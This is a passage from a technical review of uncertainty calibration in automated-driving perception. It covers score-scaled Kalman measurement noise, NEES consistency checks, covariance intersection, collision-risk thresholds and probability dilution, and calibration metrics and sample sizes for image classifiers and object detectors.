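and called the result a "noise scale adaptive" Kalman filter. Their argument for the formula is that different measurements intuitively contain different amounts of noise, and that the noise should vary with the detector's confidence. They do not derive it from measured position errors. According to *An Analysis of Kalman Filter based Object Tracking Methods* (2025), the tracker *StrongSORT* (2022) adopted the same filter. Du and colleagues reported better tracking with it, while Baisa found that it did not help.

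Others have chosen quite different formulas:

- Roberts, Iyer and Ayanian (2026), in *CalibTrack*, use a rule that divides R by the score as a baseline for comparison. They apply it only to the part of R that is specific to each camera.
- Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Detection and Tracking Based on Radar Range-Doppler Feature*, divide R by twice the average score of all detections in the frame.
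- Bredereke, Hartmann and Schultz (2025), in *A Modular Pipeline for 3D Object Tracking Using RGB Cameras*, who track tableware with six webcams, multiply the standard deviation by (2 − score)^10, so that low-scoring detections have less influence.

The table gives the factor by which each rule multiplies the preset variance. The factor for the radar rule is calculated for a frame in which all detections have the same score.

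| Rule | Score 0.5 | Score 0.9 | Score 0.95 | Score 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply variance by (1 − score) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Divide variance by score | 2.0 | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| Divide variance by twice the mean score | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Multiply standard deviation by (2 − score)^10 | 3,325 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

These rules can't all be right for the same detector. As the score rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the first rule reduces the variance by 90% and the second by about 10%. Zhang and colleagues say that they chose a simple function and that finding a better one is an open question.

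The first rule also makes R smaller than the preset value for any score above zero. If the preset value was the detector's real average error variance, the rule makes the filter overconfident on average. An engineer could compensate with a larger preset value, but the rule would still assign detections scored 0.99 a tenth of the error variance of detections scored 0.9.

When R is computed from the score, it is also most sensitive to the score where scores are least reliable. Doubling the logits in the earlier softmax example would divide R by about 23 without making the network more accurate. Recalibration would correct the inflated score, but the score still wouldn't measure position error.

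### Why a class score might predict position error

A detector's score is plausibly somewhat related to its position error, because distance, darkness and blur make an object harder both to classify and to locate. Zhang and colleagues argue that their radar detector's score falls as the signal gets noisier, and noise also affects the measured position. The relation should be closer in detectors whose score is trained to reflect box overlap than in those whose score reflects only the class.

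Jiang and colleagues found only a weak correlation between class score and box overlap, and they measured overlap in the image. A vehicle needs an object's position on the ground, in metres. With a camera, the largest error in that position is usually in depth. A box can fit a distant pedestrian almost perfectly in the image while her estimated distance is off by metres.

Some causes of position error hardly affect the class score. Osterburg and colleagues point out that sensors often see only part of a long vehicle, which leaves its centre and extent ambiguous. The rear of a truck is easy to recognize, so the detector may give it a score of 0.99 even though the truck's centre could be several metres further on. The (1 − score) rule would give this detection the smallest R in the scene.

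False detections, such as a poster mistaken for a pedestrian, are a separate problem from inaccurate position measurements. A larger R reduces the influence of the false box, but the filter still treats it as a noisy measurement of a real pedestrian. The probability that the object exists belongs in the existence filter, as in the tracker by Küppers described earlier.

A team can test the connection on its own data by grouping detections by score and measuring the squared position error in each group. If the error falls as the score rises, the team can set R for each score from the measured errors. Roberts and colleagues train a small network to predict R for each detection from ten inputs, including the detection score, estimated depth, box shape and camera identity.

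### One update with a score of 0.95

Suppose the filter's prediction for the pedestrian has an error variance of 0.5 m², and the detector's real error variance is 1 m², which is also the preset R. The two errors are independent. The detection scores 0.95, so the (1 − score) rule sets R to 0.05 m².

| | Correct R of 1 m² | Scaled R of 0.05 m² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Variance the filter claims | 0.33 m² | 0.045 m² |
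| Real error variance | 0.33 m² | 0.83 m² |

The real error variance follows from the weights the filter actually used:

(1 − K)² · 0.5 + K² · 1 = 0.004 + 0.826 = 0.83

The real variance was 0.5 m² before the detection arrived. Adding the detection made the filter's estimate less accurate but reduced its computed variance by a factor of 11.

An update makes the position estimate worse than ignoring the detection would whenever the gain is more than twice the correct one. In this example, the rule produces such a gain whenever the scaled R is below 0.25, which corresponds to a score above 0.75.

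With a gain near 1, the filter repeats the latest detection, so the error variance of its position estimate can't rise above 1 m². But the variance it reports can keep shrinking toward zero as the score approaches 1. At a score of 0.999, the filter would report a variance of 0.001 m² for an estimate whose real error variance is almost 1 m².

More detections make the position estimate more accurate, but the filter still understates its variance. Suppose the pedestrian stands still and the detector finds her 21 times in all, each time with a score of 0.95 and an independent error. The real variance of the position estimate falls to 0.047 m², so the estimate is good, but the filter computes a variance of 0.0024 m², about 20 times less. Anyone who checks only the position on recorded data would conclude that the tracker works well.

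### Normalized estimation error squared

The normalized estimation error squared (NEES) checks the claimed variance against the real error. In one dimension it is the squared error divided by the variance the filter claimed. With an error vector e and a covariance matrix P,

NEES = eᵀ P⁻¹ e

For a filter with correct covariances, the average equals the number of dimensions measured. A higher average means the filter is overconfident, and a lower one means it is underconfident. The worked example measures one dimension, so the average should be 1. With the correct R it is 0.33 / 0.33 = 1, and with the scaled R it is 0.83 / 0.045, or about 18.

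If the errors are Gaussian, each NEES value follows a chi-squared distribution, so a team can also count how often the values exceed the 95% point, which should happen in 5% of cases. With the scaled R, the filter's 95% interval extends only 0.42 m to either side of the estimate, and the pedestrian is outside it about 65% of the time.

NEES requires the true position, so it only works in simulation or on annotated recordings. *Self-Assessment for Single-Object Tracking in Clutter Using Subjective Logic* (2022) names it as one of two classical consistency measures for Kalman filters. The other is the normalized innovation squared, which replaces the error with the difference between the detection and the prediction. A vehicle can compute that difference while driving, but this measure tests the prediction and R together, so a large value could come from either.

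An average NEES can hide errors, as the ECE can. A one-dimensional filter that averages 0.2 in daylight and 1.8 at night has an overall average of 1, which is the target, if half the data comes from each. Roberts and colleagues therefore train their network to reach the target separately in each condition, such as clean images, simulated bad weather and added noise. They also train it so that two of its error ellipses contain 86.5% and 95% of the errors, because a correct average doesn't guarantee that the ellipses contain the right share.

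Multiplying by a single number can correct a covariance that is wrong by a constant factor. For two-dimensional ground positions, Roberts and colleagues divide the average NEES by 2 and multiply every covariance by the result. The factors were 0.11 and 0.18 on two pedestrian datasets, so the original hand-tuned covariances were five to nine times too large. They computed these factors from a trimmed average, which leaves out extreme errors. The corrected covariances therefore fit typical detections but may be too small for the worst ones, which matter most for collision checking.

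The procedure also counts only detections within 3 metres of a real pedestrian. That is sensible for estimating measurement noise, but it means false detections can't raise the NEES, so a good value doesn't measure how often the detector reports objects that don't exist.

### Errors that sensors share

The Kalman update assumes that the detection's error is independent of the prediction's. This assumption fails when two cameras rely on the same inaccurate map, or when two networks are trained on the same images. If two estimates each have a variance of 1 m² and their errors are identical, the Kalman update computes a combined variance of 0.5 m², but the real variance is still 1 m².

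Covariance intersection is the conservative answer when nobody knows the correlation. It combines two estimates x₁ and x₂, with covariances P₁ and P₂, using a weight w between 0 and 1:

P⁻¹ = w · P₁⁻¹ + (1 − w) · P₂⁻¹

x = P · [w · P₁⁻¹ · x₁ + (1 − w) · P₂⁻¹ · x₂]

A Kalman update adds the inverse covariances of the two estimates at full weight. Covariance intersection takes their weighted average, with weights w and 1 − w, so it never counts the same information twice. For Gaussian estimates, covariance intersection is the same as log-linear pooling with weights that sum to 1. If neither input covariance is too small for the actual error in its estimate, the fused covariance isn't either, however the errors are correlated. The usual choice of w is the one that makes the fused covariance smallest.

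In one dimension, covariance intersection keeps the estimate with the smaller variance, so the second sensor adds nothing. In two dimensions, the second sensor can help. Suppose a camera locates a pedestrian with a variance of 0.1 m² sideways and 4 m² in depth, and a radar has these variances swapped. With w = 0.5, covariance intersection gives a variance of about 0.2 m² in both directions. A Kalman update would give about 0.1 m², which is right only if the errors are independent.

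Covariance intersection does not protect against a measurement covariance R scaled by the network's score, because its guarantee holds only if the input covariances don't understate the real errors. In the worked example, it would keep the detection, which has an assigned variance of 0.05 m², and discard the prediction, which has a variance of 0.5 m². The real variance would then be 1 m², higher than after the Kalman update. A team therefore has to correct the input covariances before using covariance intersection.

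When the source of the shared error is known, a less wasteful option is to separate it from the rest of R. Roberts and colleagues split R into a part that all detections share, from errors in the cameras' positions and calibration, and a part specific to each camera. They fuse only the specific parts and add the shared part once at the end. Suppose four cameras each have a specific variance of 0.4 m² and a shared variance of 0.1 m². Treating their total errors as independent gives a fused variance of 0.5/4 = 0.125 m². The split gives 0.4/4 + 0.1 = 0.2 m², which is correct if the specific errors are independent.

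### When braking is worth its cost

A planner uses the filter's covariance to compute the probability p of a collision if the vehicle continues. Suppose braking costs B, counting delay, discomfort and the risk of being hit from behind, and a collision costs C. If braking always prevents the collision, its cost is B, while continuing has an expected cost of p · C. Braking is therefore the better choice when

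p > B / C

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as braking, the threshold for braking is a collision probability of 0.001. If braking prevents only half of the collisions, the threshold rises to 0.002.

With this threshold, computing a risk of 0.9 when the real risk is 0.7 doesn't change the decision, because the vehicle brakes either way. Confusing 0.005 with 0.0005 does change it. If the planner computes 0.0005 when the real risk is 0.005, the vehicle continues at an expected cost of 5B, when braking would have cost B. If it computes 0.005 when the real risk is 0.0005, the vehicle brakes at a cost of B, when continuing would have had an expected cost of 0.5B.

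Errors of this size barely affect the usual calibration measures. Even if every case had a stated risk of 0.0005 and a real risk of 0.005, the ECE would be only 0.0045. Finding the error also takes a lot of data. Among 10,000 cases with a real risk of 0.001, about 10 would end in a collision, give or take 3, and 3,000 cases without a collision would still be compatible with that risk.

The Kalman example shows how large the error in p can be. Suppose the filter places the pedestrian 2 m to the side of the vehicle's path, and a collision occurs if she is within 0.8 m of it. The collision risk is about 1 in 100 million with the filter's variance of 0.045 m², but about 9% with the real variance of 0.83 m². The position estimate and the formula are correct and identical in both calculations, so the understated variance alone would make the planner continue when it should brake.

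### Chance constraints

Many planners don't assign a cost to a collision. They use a chance constraint, which rejects any motion whose computed collision probability exceeds a set limit, and choose the cheapest of the remaining motions. In Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, the planner samples 400 control sequences per cycle and computes a collision probability for each of 40 time steps, covering two seconds. The limit applies at every step:

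P(collision at time t) ≤ δ for every t

The constraint is easier to specify than a cost ratio, but it is less flexible. A motion with a risk just below δ is acceptable even if a slightly slower one would have almost no risk. Serfling and colleagues reduce this problem by also adding a penalty proportional to the risk.

Limiting the collision risk at each time step doesn't limit the total risk of a motion to the same value. If each of 40 steps reaches a limit of δ = 0.1%, the total risk can be anywhere from 0.1% to 4%, depending on how much the collision events at different steps overlap. Risk also adds up across objects when the limit applies to each one separately. If twenty pedestrians each carry an independent risk of 0.05%, each is within a limit of 0.1%, but their combined risk is about 1%. Serfling and colleagues avoid this problem with per-object limits by computing one joint probability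 for all pedestrians.

Their paper also states the risk limit inconsistently. It sets a parameter σ to 0.95 and allows a collision probability of at most 1 − σ, or 5%. But the rejection step, as written, discards a motion only if its collision probability exceeds σ, so it would accept a risk of 94%.

Serfling and colleagues state that the guarantee assumes calibrated uncertainty from the modules before the planner. If the covariances are too small, a planner can satisfy its constraint at every step and still collide at a rate far above δ. An engineer who knows this may enlarge all the covariances as a precaution.

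### How more uncertainty can lower the computed risk

Take the same obstacle, 2 m away, with a collision if it is within 0.8 m. For a Gaussian position error with standard deviation s, the collision probability is

p = Φ(−1.2 / s) − Φ(−2.8 / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 1.2 m and 2.8 m are the distances from the estimate to the two edges of the collision zone.

| Standard deviation | Computed collision probability |
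| --- | --- |
| 0.3 m | 0.00003 |
| 1 m | 0.11 |
| 2 m | 0.19 |
| 5 m | 0.12 |
| 20 m | 0.03 |

At first, more uncertainty raises the computed risk by spreading probability into the collision zone. Beyond a standard deviation of about 1.9 m, more probability spreads past the zone than into it, and the computed risk falls. Analysts of satellite encounters call this probability dilution. A planner with a 5% limit would reject the motion at standard deviations of 1, 2 and 5 m but accept it at 20 m. With a 20% limit, it would accept the motion at any level of uncertainty, because the computed risk never gets that high.

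In two dimensions, dilution begins at a lower level of uncertainty because the probability spreads over an area. With equal uncertainty in both directions and a collision radius of 0.8 m, the risk exceeds 5% only for standard deviations between about 1.0 and 1.9 m. Predictions of a pedestrian's position a few seconds ahead can easily have a standard deviation above 1.9 m. Serfling and colleagues attribute some of the unsafe behaviour in their simulations to dilution.

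A lower risk limit makes dilution much less of a problem. With the threshold of 0.001 from the cost calculation, the two-dimensional risk becomes too small to trigger braking only when the standard deviation exceeds about 18 m. Dilution is therefore mainly a danger for planners with loose limits or uncertainty that is very large compared with the objects they must avoid.

Satellites are in the second group. Hejduk, Snow and Newman say in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* that operators typically move a satellite when the collision probability reaches 1 in 10,000. For example, if two satellites have a combined radius of 20 m and their relative position is uncertain by more than about 1.4 km in each direction, the calculated probability stays below that threshold even if the estimated paths cross exactly. Hejduk and colleagues compare this to two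 cars in a large car park. If all you know is that both are somewhere in it, they are probably not next to each other, but you don't know that they are far apart.

### False confidence

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2019) argued that dilution is one case of a general defect they called false confidence. Their false confidence theorem holds that whenever a method expresses its conclusions as a probability distribution, there are false statements to which it is very likely to assign a high probability. For two satellites on a collision course, "they will miss each other" is such a statement, and noisier data make it look more probable. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) explains that the standard satellite calculation is a Bayesian posterior with a flat prior, which treats every relative position as equally plausible before the measurement.

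Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, reproduced the effect in a simplified case. They set the collision distance at 2.00 and the true distance at 1.99, so the satellites barely collide, and simulated 100,000 measurements at each noise level. As the noise increased, the Bayesian calculation gave increasing confidence that the satellites would not collide.

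They propose a confidence distribution instead, which must be right at a stated rate over repeated measurements, whatever the true distance. In one of their examples, the measured distance is 5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2.5. The Bayesian collision probability is about 0.05, while the confidence distribution gives 0.22, which is the chance of measuring a distance of 5 or more if the true distance were exactly 2.

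In *the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argues that a low collision probability is correct, not a defect, when one knows nothing about the two satellites, since any given pair rarely collides. The commenter also finds the theorem unsurprising, because if you draw a small enough circle around a bullet hole, you would have been nearly certain before the shot that the bullet would land outside it.

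Both sides are right, but about different frequencies, and a safe vehicle must do well on both. Calibration measures how often a collision follows a given stated risk, while Balch, Martin and Ferson ask how often the planner stated a low risk among the cases that were heading for a collision. Suppose a sensor is so poor that the planner computes a 3% risk in every encounter, and 3% of the encounters do end in a collision. The risk is perfectly calibrated, but a planner with a limit of 5% never brakes and has every one of those collisions.

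This defence of diluted probabilities holds only if the large uncertainty is real. If the real standard deviation is 2 m and an engineer enlarges it to 20 m as a safety margin, the computed risk falls from 0.19 to 0.03. The filter then overstates the uncertainty in the position, which makes the planner overestimate the probability that the way is clear.

Hejduk and colleagues conclude that operators should treat diluted probabilities like any others when deciding whether to move a satellite. Because manoeuvres interrupt the mission and carry their own risks, the researchers want positive evidence of danger before operators act. They also expect more conservative methods to add considerably to operators' workload. Uncertainty usually shrinks as the encounter approaches, so a satellite in real danger will often show a rising probability in the days before. A vehicle may have only a second or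 two for uncertainty to shrink, but it can slow down to get a better look, which is usually far less disruptive than a satellite manoeuvre.

A planner can avoid dilution by checking whether a confidence region overlaps the collision zone, instead of using a collision probability. *Space Oddity?*, a statistical study of satellite encounters, likewise recommends drawing conclusions about the miss distance, because the usual estimate of collision probability can be badly biased. In the example with the obstacle at 2 m, a standard deviation of 0.3 m gives a 95% interval from 1.4 to 2.6 m, which is clear of the collision zone. With a standard deviation of 1 m, the interval reaches into the zone, and with 20 m it covers the zone completely. Enlarging the covariance can only make this test stricter. However, the test also makes the vehicle stop for any obstacle whose position is very uncertain.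 At a standard deviation of 20 m, 97% of those obstacles would not have been in its way.

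## Measurements of calibration in classifiers and detectors

The harm a score does in a filter or planner depends on how far it is from the observed frequency. Researchers have measured this gap mostly on image classifiers, where each image has one label and a prediction is either right or wrong. The results differ between generations of networks. Calibration is harder to measure in detectors, and researchers still disagree about what to count.

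### The 2017 finding

Guo and colleagues measured ECE with 15 bins on six image datasets and several collections of text. Most networks had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10. On two of the image datasets, they also tested LeNet, a five-layer network design from 1998:

| Network | ECE on CIFAR-10 | ECE on CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet, 5 layers | 0.030 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet, 40 layers | 0.033 | 0.104 |
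| Wide ResNet, 32 layers | 0.045 | 0.150 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 0.046 | 0.165 |

The paper opens by comparing LeNet with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, where the ResNet was more accurate but clearly overconfident. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes instead of 100, the gap between old and new networks was much smaller.

Two datasets had an ECE below 0.01, but a low ECE is less reassuring when the error rate is also low. Scores can't go above 1, so the ECE of a network that is overconfident throughout can't exceed its error rate. On photographs of house numbers, the error rate was 1.98% and the ECE was 0.0044. If all of the ECE came from overconfidence, the scores implied an error rate of about 1.5%. Guo and colleagues note that the ratio of ECE to error was similar to that on other datasets.

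"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" tested possible causes of miscalibration by varying one feature of a network at a time. Making a ResNet deeper or wider reduced its classification error but substantially raised its expected calibration error (ECE). Batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network during training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved calibration well past the point of best accuracy.

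These results are consistent with the mechanism from the first section, since a larger network fits its training images more easily and weight decay discourages inflated logits. But they don't prove it, and experiments on a few designs couldn't show whether later networks would follow the same trend.

### Newer classifiers

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Two recent families without convolutions, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks from 2017. Within most families, larger networks had somewhat higher calibration error but made fewer mistakes.

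The amount of training data did not explain the difference. Minderer and colleagues increased the pretraining data for BiT, a family of ResNets, from 1.3 million to 300 million images. Accuracy improved, but after temperature scaling the ECE of one of these networks stayed between 0.018 and 0.019. They suspect architecture matters most. This is plausible, but the families also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture.

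Minderer and colleagues also tested CLIP, a vision-language model that classifies an image by comparing it with class names written as text. CLIP was well calibrated given its accuracy when tested with the 1,000 class names of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Its softmax covers whatever names the user supplies, so a robot that uses only "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "car" will get different scores for the same image, and the calibration of those scores would need a separate check.

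*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that the newer networks ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, so if it was underconfident at every score level, its average score was only about 0.77. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038.

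Hekler and colleagues list heavy regularization and data augmentation among the possible causes, but did not test them. Label smoothing, a common form of regularization, would have this effect because it trains the network towards a score of about 0.9 for the correct class, instead of 1, even when the image is unambiguous.

Hekler and colleagues suggest that underconfidence may be an advantage where safety matters. In a vehicle, whether it helps depends on which component uses the score. A pedestrian detection that should score 0.7 but scores 0.5 falls below a tracker's threshold of 0.6, and Bayesian fusion gives an underconfident camera too little weight relative to worse sensors.

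The ImageNet pattern also did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues retrained the networks on four medical datasets, and the convolutional networks, including the old ResNet, were better calibrated than the transformers on all four. A driving team that retrains a network on its own images could see a similar reversal.

Modern networks are therefore no longer generally overconfident. Most of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested were, and some newer ones still are. A team can't tell from a network's age, size or accuracy whether the scores are too high or too low, so it has to measure their calibration on its own data.

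Minderer and colleagues also asked whether to prefer a more accurate network or a better calibrated one. They compared two BiT networks for a user who can decline to decide for a fixed penalty. The more accurate network had an error rate 8 percentage points lower but an ECE 0.009 higher. It incurred a lower total penalty unless the user declined more than 70% of cases. This is not surprising, given the large difference in accuracy and the small difference in calibration, and it provides little evidence about planners whose decisions depend on risks of 0.001.

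### Which boxes to count

The most common calibration measure for detectors is detection ECE (D-ECE), which *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) introduced. It is the ordinary ECE with precision in place of accuracy. The result depends heavily on which of the detector's boxes are included.

Detectors can output many more boxes than there are objects. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) reports that the detector ATSS output 86.4 boxes per image on COCO, a set of everyday photographs with an average of 7.3 objects each. A wrong box with a score near zero is well calibrated, so many such boxes lower the average calibration error (D-ECE). If ten boxes have a gap of 0.20 between score and precision and ninety have no gap, D-ECE is 0.02. Oksuz and colleagues showed this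 effect by adding one-pixel dummy boxes with a score of zero, which improved measured calibration without changing any real detection.

Researchers often ignore boxes with scores below 0.3 for this reason, but a fixed cut-off favours some detectors over others. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) compared five detectors on COCO and found that RS R-CNN had the worst D-ECE at a cut-off of 0.3 and the best at 0.7. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) averages the error over a range of cut-offs, which avoids an arbitrary choice. However, someone using a tracker that drops boxes below 0.6 needs to know the error for the boxes it keeps.

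Non-maximum suppression can make a detector's measured calibration better or worse. Suppose three overlapping boxes around one woman each score 0.9. Only one of them can count as correct, so precision is 1/3 before suppression and 1 afterwards. But suppression also keeps the highest of several noisy scores, which tends to be too high. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work by Schwaiger and colleagues in which suppression made calibration worse. Calibration should be measured on the boxes that survive suppression, since a fusion filter receives only those.

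Detection transformers such as DETR learn to avoid duplicate boxes, so they don't need a separate step to suppress them. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, argue that training leads such a network to give one box per object a calibrated score and the other boxes scores close to zero, even when those boxes fit the object well. The calibrated boxes can't be identified with certainty at run time, so calibration depends on the rule used to select boxes.

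The training loss can also build in an error. Park and colleagues mention that DETR's loss gives background cases less weight, for example 0.1. If a candidate box matches a real object with probability π, the score that minimizes this weighted loss is

π / (π + 0.1 · (1 − π))

For π = 0.5, the score is 0.91. A perfectly trained network would therefore be overconfident about objects that may not exist. Huseljic and colleagues improved a detector's calibration by retraining its last layer with a different background weight, which fits this explanation.

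### When a box counts as correct

Measured calibration depends on the overlap threshold, as the first section showed. Averaging over several thresholds, as *Beyond Classification* (2023) does, doesn't solve this. Kuzucu and colleagues point out that a box with an IoU of 0.6 is correct at a threshold of 0.5 and wrong at 0.7. If its score is s, its error is 1 − s at the first threshold and s at the second, so the average error is 0.5 for any score.

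For very small objects, the overlap (IoU) becomes unreliable. A box of the right size that is two pixels too far to one side has an IoU of 0.94 for a person 60 pixels wide, but 0.5 for a person 6 pixels wide. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a study of tiny people in infrared drone images, therefore replaces IoU with a measure that doesn't depend on scale. The paper treats IoU as stable for cameras on vehicles, though distant pedestrians can be only a few pixels wide there too.

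Missing annotations also make a detector look more overconfident than it is, because a correct detection of a pedestrian the annotator overlooked counts as false. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) examines label errors in standard datasets, but it uses the original annotations to correct the detectors' scores, so some of those errors probably carry over into the corrected scores.

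### Missed objects and empty road

D-ECE is computed only over predicted boxes, so missed objects don't affect it. Suppose a detector returns 50 boxes in scenes with 100 pedestrians, scores each box 0.9, and is right 45 times. Its D-ECE is zero even though it missed 55 pedestrians. Park and colleagues note that a detector can do better on measures of this kind by discarding nearly all its predictions. They propose an object-level calibration error, which groups predictions by real object and adds a penalty for each object that has none.

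*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that the Faster R-CNN detector that Oksuz and colleagues adapted for driving erred mostly by missing objects at its chosen cut-off.

A planner also needs the probability that a patch of road is empty, which standard detectors don't output. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tried to derive this probability from the scores of two detectors, Faster R-CNN and CenterNet. The scores were calibrated for single pixels, but calibration worsened as the region grew. For test boxes of size 1,000, where 1 is a single pixel, the ECE was 0.99, close to the worst possible value.

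The likely reason is that multiplying the pixel probabilities treats the pixels as independent, an error that also occurs when fusing repeated frames. Neighbouring pixels are usually empty or occupied together. If each of 1,000 pixels is empty with probability 0.99, multiplying gives a probability of 0.00004 that the whole region is empty. A correction fitted to boxes of one size reduced the ECE to 0.002, but on boxes of other sizes the error was about as large as before.

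### Localization-aware calibration and self-aware detection

Oksuz and colleagues wanted a detection score to reflect the quality of the box's position as well as its class. Their localization-aware ECE (LaECE) compares the score with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes. For each class, with the boxes sorted into 25 bins by score,

LaECE = Σ_j (n_j / n) · |conf(j) − precision(j) · IoU(j)|

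The overall figure is the average over the classes, so a detector can't make up for bad scores on cyclists with good scores on cars, which are far more common. Oksuz and colleagues measured it on images from different datasets than the detectors' training images:

| Detector | Everyday objects | Driving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.433 | 0.265 |
| RS R-CNN | 0.320 | not tested |
| Deformable DETR | 0.159 | not tested |
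| ATSS | 0.157 | 0.168 |

Faster R-CNN was overconfident. ATSS multiplies its class score by a localization score, which is the kind of product that LaECE rewards.

A low LaECE is the wrong target for Bayesian fusion, however. Suppose boxes with a score of 0.9 are correct nine times in ten and have an average IoU of 0.85. An existence filter could use that score as a probability, but LaECE compares it with 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 and records an error of 0.135. Some of the error in the table may be of this kind. Kuzucu and colleagues later removed the overlap threshold, so that a calibrated score equals the expected IoU, which is informative about the box but is no longer the probability of an event.

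Oksuz and colleagues also proposed a broader test, self-aware object detection, in which the detector has to give calibrated scores, cope with degraded images and reject images that contain none of the objects it knows. It decides whether to reject an image by averaging 1 − score over its three highest-scoring detections. On the driving data, Faster R-CNN's average was higher for a random unfamiliar image than for a random familiar one in about 97% of pairs.

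That works well for whole images, but a vehicle meets mixed scenes. If a flock of sheep crosses the road beside three parked cars, the cars could all score highly, and the detector would accept the image. It could also reject an image of an empty road because there is no object to score highly. On the combined measure, which runs from 0 to 1, the best detector reached 0.435 for everyday objects and 0.447 for driving. Oksuz and colleagues advise extra care before using such detectors where safety is critical.

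### No consistently best type of detector

The advantage that Minderer and colleagues found for transformers does not reliably extend to detectors. Deformable DETR was among the better calibrated detectors in Oksuz and colleagues' tests. But *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared driving detectors in different weather and found that the transformer DETR had the largest calibration error, while small one-stage detectors were more consistent. The two studies used different versions of DETR and different measures, so they don't strictly contradict each other.

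How a detector is trained can affect its calibration more than its design does. Kuzucu and colleagues found that earlier studies had trained Deformable DETR on Cityscapes, a small set of street scenes, with settings meant for the much larger COCO. When they trained it four times as long and on larger images, D-ECE fell from 0.138 to 0.029, and accuracy rose. Longer training had worsened the log loss of the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, but it helped here, apparently because the Cityscapes detector had not finished learning. Published calibration errors can therefore reflect a poorly trained baseline.

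LiDAR detectors have similar problems, as Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Can We Trust You?*, found for both class scores and positions.

### What one average hides

Minderer and colleagues describe two biases in any ECE computed from bins. One is that grouping predictions can only hide calibration errors. If half the predictions in a bin score 0.91 and are right 99% of the time, and the other half score 0.99 and are right 91% of the time, the bin's average score and accuracy are both 0.95, so the measured gap is zero.

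Chance has the opposite effect and raises the measured error, because a small bin rarely contains exactly the expected share of correct predictions. With 100 cases per bin, even a perfectly calibrated network shows an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 0.04 if it is right half the time, and about 0.017 if it is right 95% of the time. This makes more accurate networks look better calibrated. For one family of networks, Minderer and colleagues could make ECE rise or fall with accuracy by changing the number of bins. Small differences in ECE between two detectors mean little unless the bins and the number of cases are the same.

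Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. Take 1,000 detections of pedestrians, all with a score of 0.8:

| Distance | Detections | Share correct | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near | 800 | 0.85 | 0.05 too low |
| Far | 200 | 0.60 | 0.20 too high |
| All | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0 |

Real detectors show such patterns. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) describes confidence scores whose bias depends on box size. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that detectors are generally worse calibrated at the edges of the image, where a pedestrian walking in from the side first appears, than in the middle. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) adds that the calibration error can also vary by class, scale or region when the data changes.

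D-ECE can group boxes by horizontal position, vertical position, width and height as well as score. Five bins for each of these five quantities make 3,125 combinations, so getting 100 boxes in each would require more than 300,000 detections, even if they were spread evenly.

The usual top-label ECE also ignores every class except the one with the highest score. Huseljic and colleagues found that detectors often looked well calibrated for the top class while their other class probabilities were not. In their example, a detector gives 0.6 to "pedestrian" and 0.4 to "e-scooter driver". The 0.4 must also be well calibrated if a trajectory predictor uses all class probabilities, as HAICU does.

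Rare cases barely affect the average. If wheelchair users make up one in 1,000 cases, they can add at most 0.001 to the ECE, even if every score for them is completely wrong.

### How many cases a low error rate requires

A team can test a rare case separately, but it needs enough examples. If the real error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)^n. To rule out an error rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, that chance has to be at most 0.05, which gives

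n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

| Error rate to rule out | Independent cases needed, all without error |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

If there is a single error, supporting a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 cases. The same arithmetic applies to high scores. To support the claim that detections scored 0.999 or higher are wrong less than once in 1,000 times, a team needs about 3,000 such detections, all correct. To support it separately for each combination of day or night, near or far, and adult or child, the team needs about 3,000 for each of the eight combinations, or 24,000 in total.

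Independence is the hardest condition to satisfy. At ten frames per second, 3,000 frames are five minutes of video, perhaps with only a few dozen pedestrians. If the detector repeats its error for as long as a person is in view, the effective sample size is the number of different people, and even they are not fully independent because they share the weather and the street lighting. The driving test set of Oksuz and colleagues has 45,000 images before they add artificial corruption. If the images were independent and a detector made no mistakes on them, the result would support an error rate below 1 in 15,000 images.

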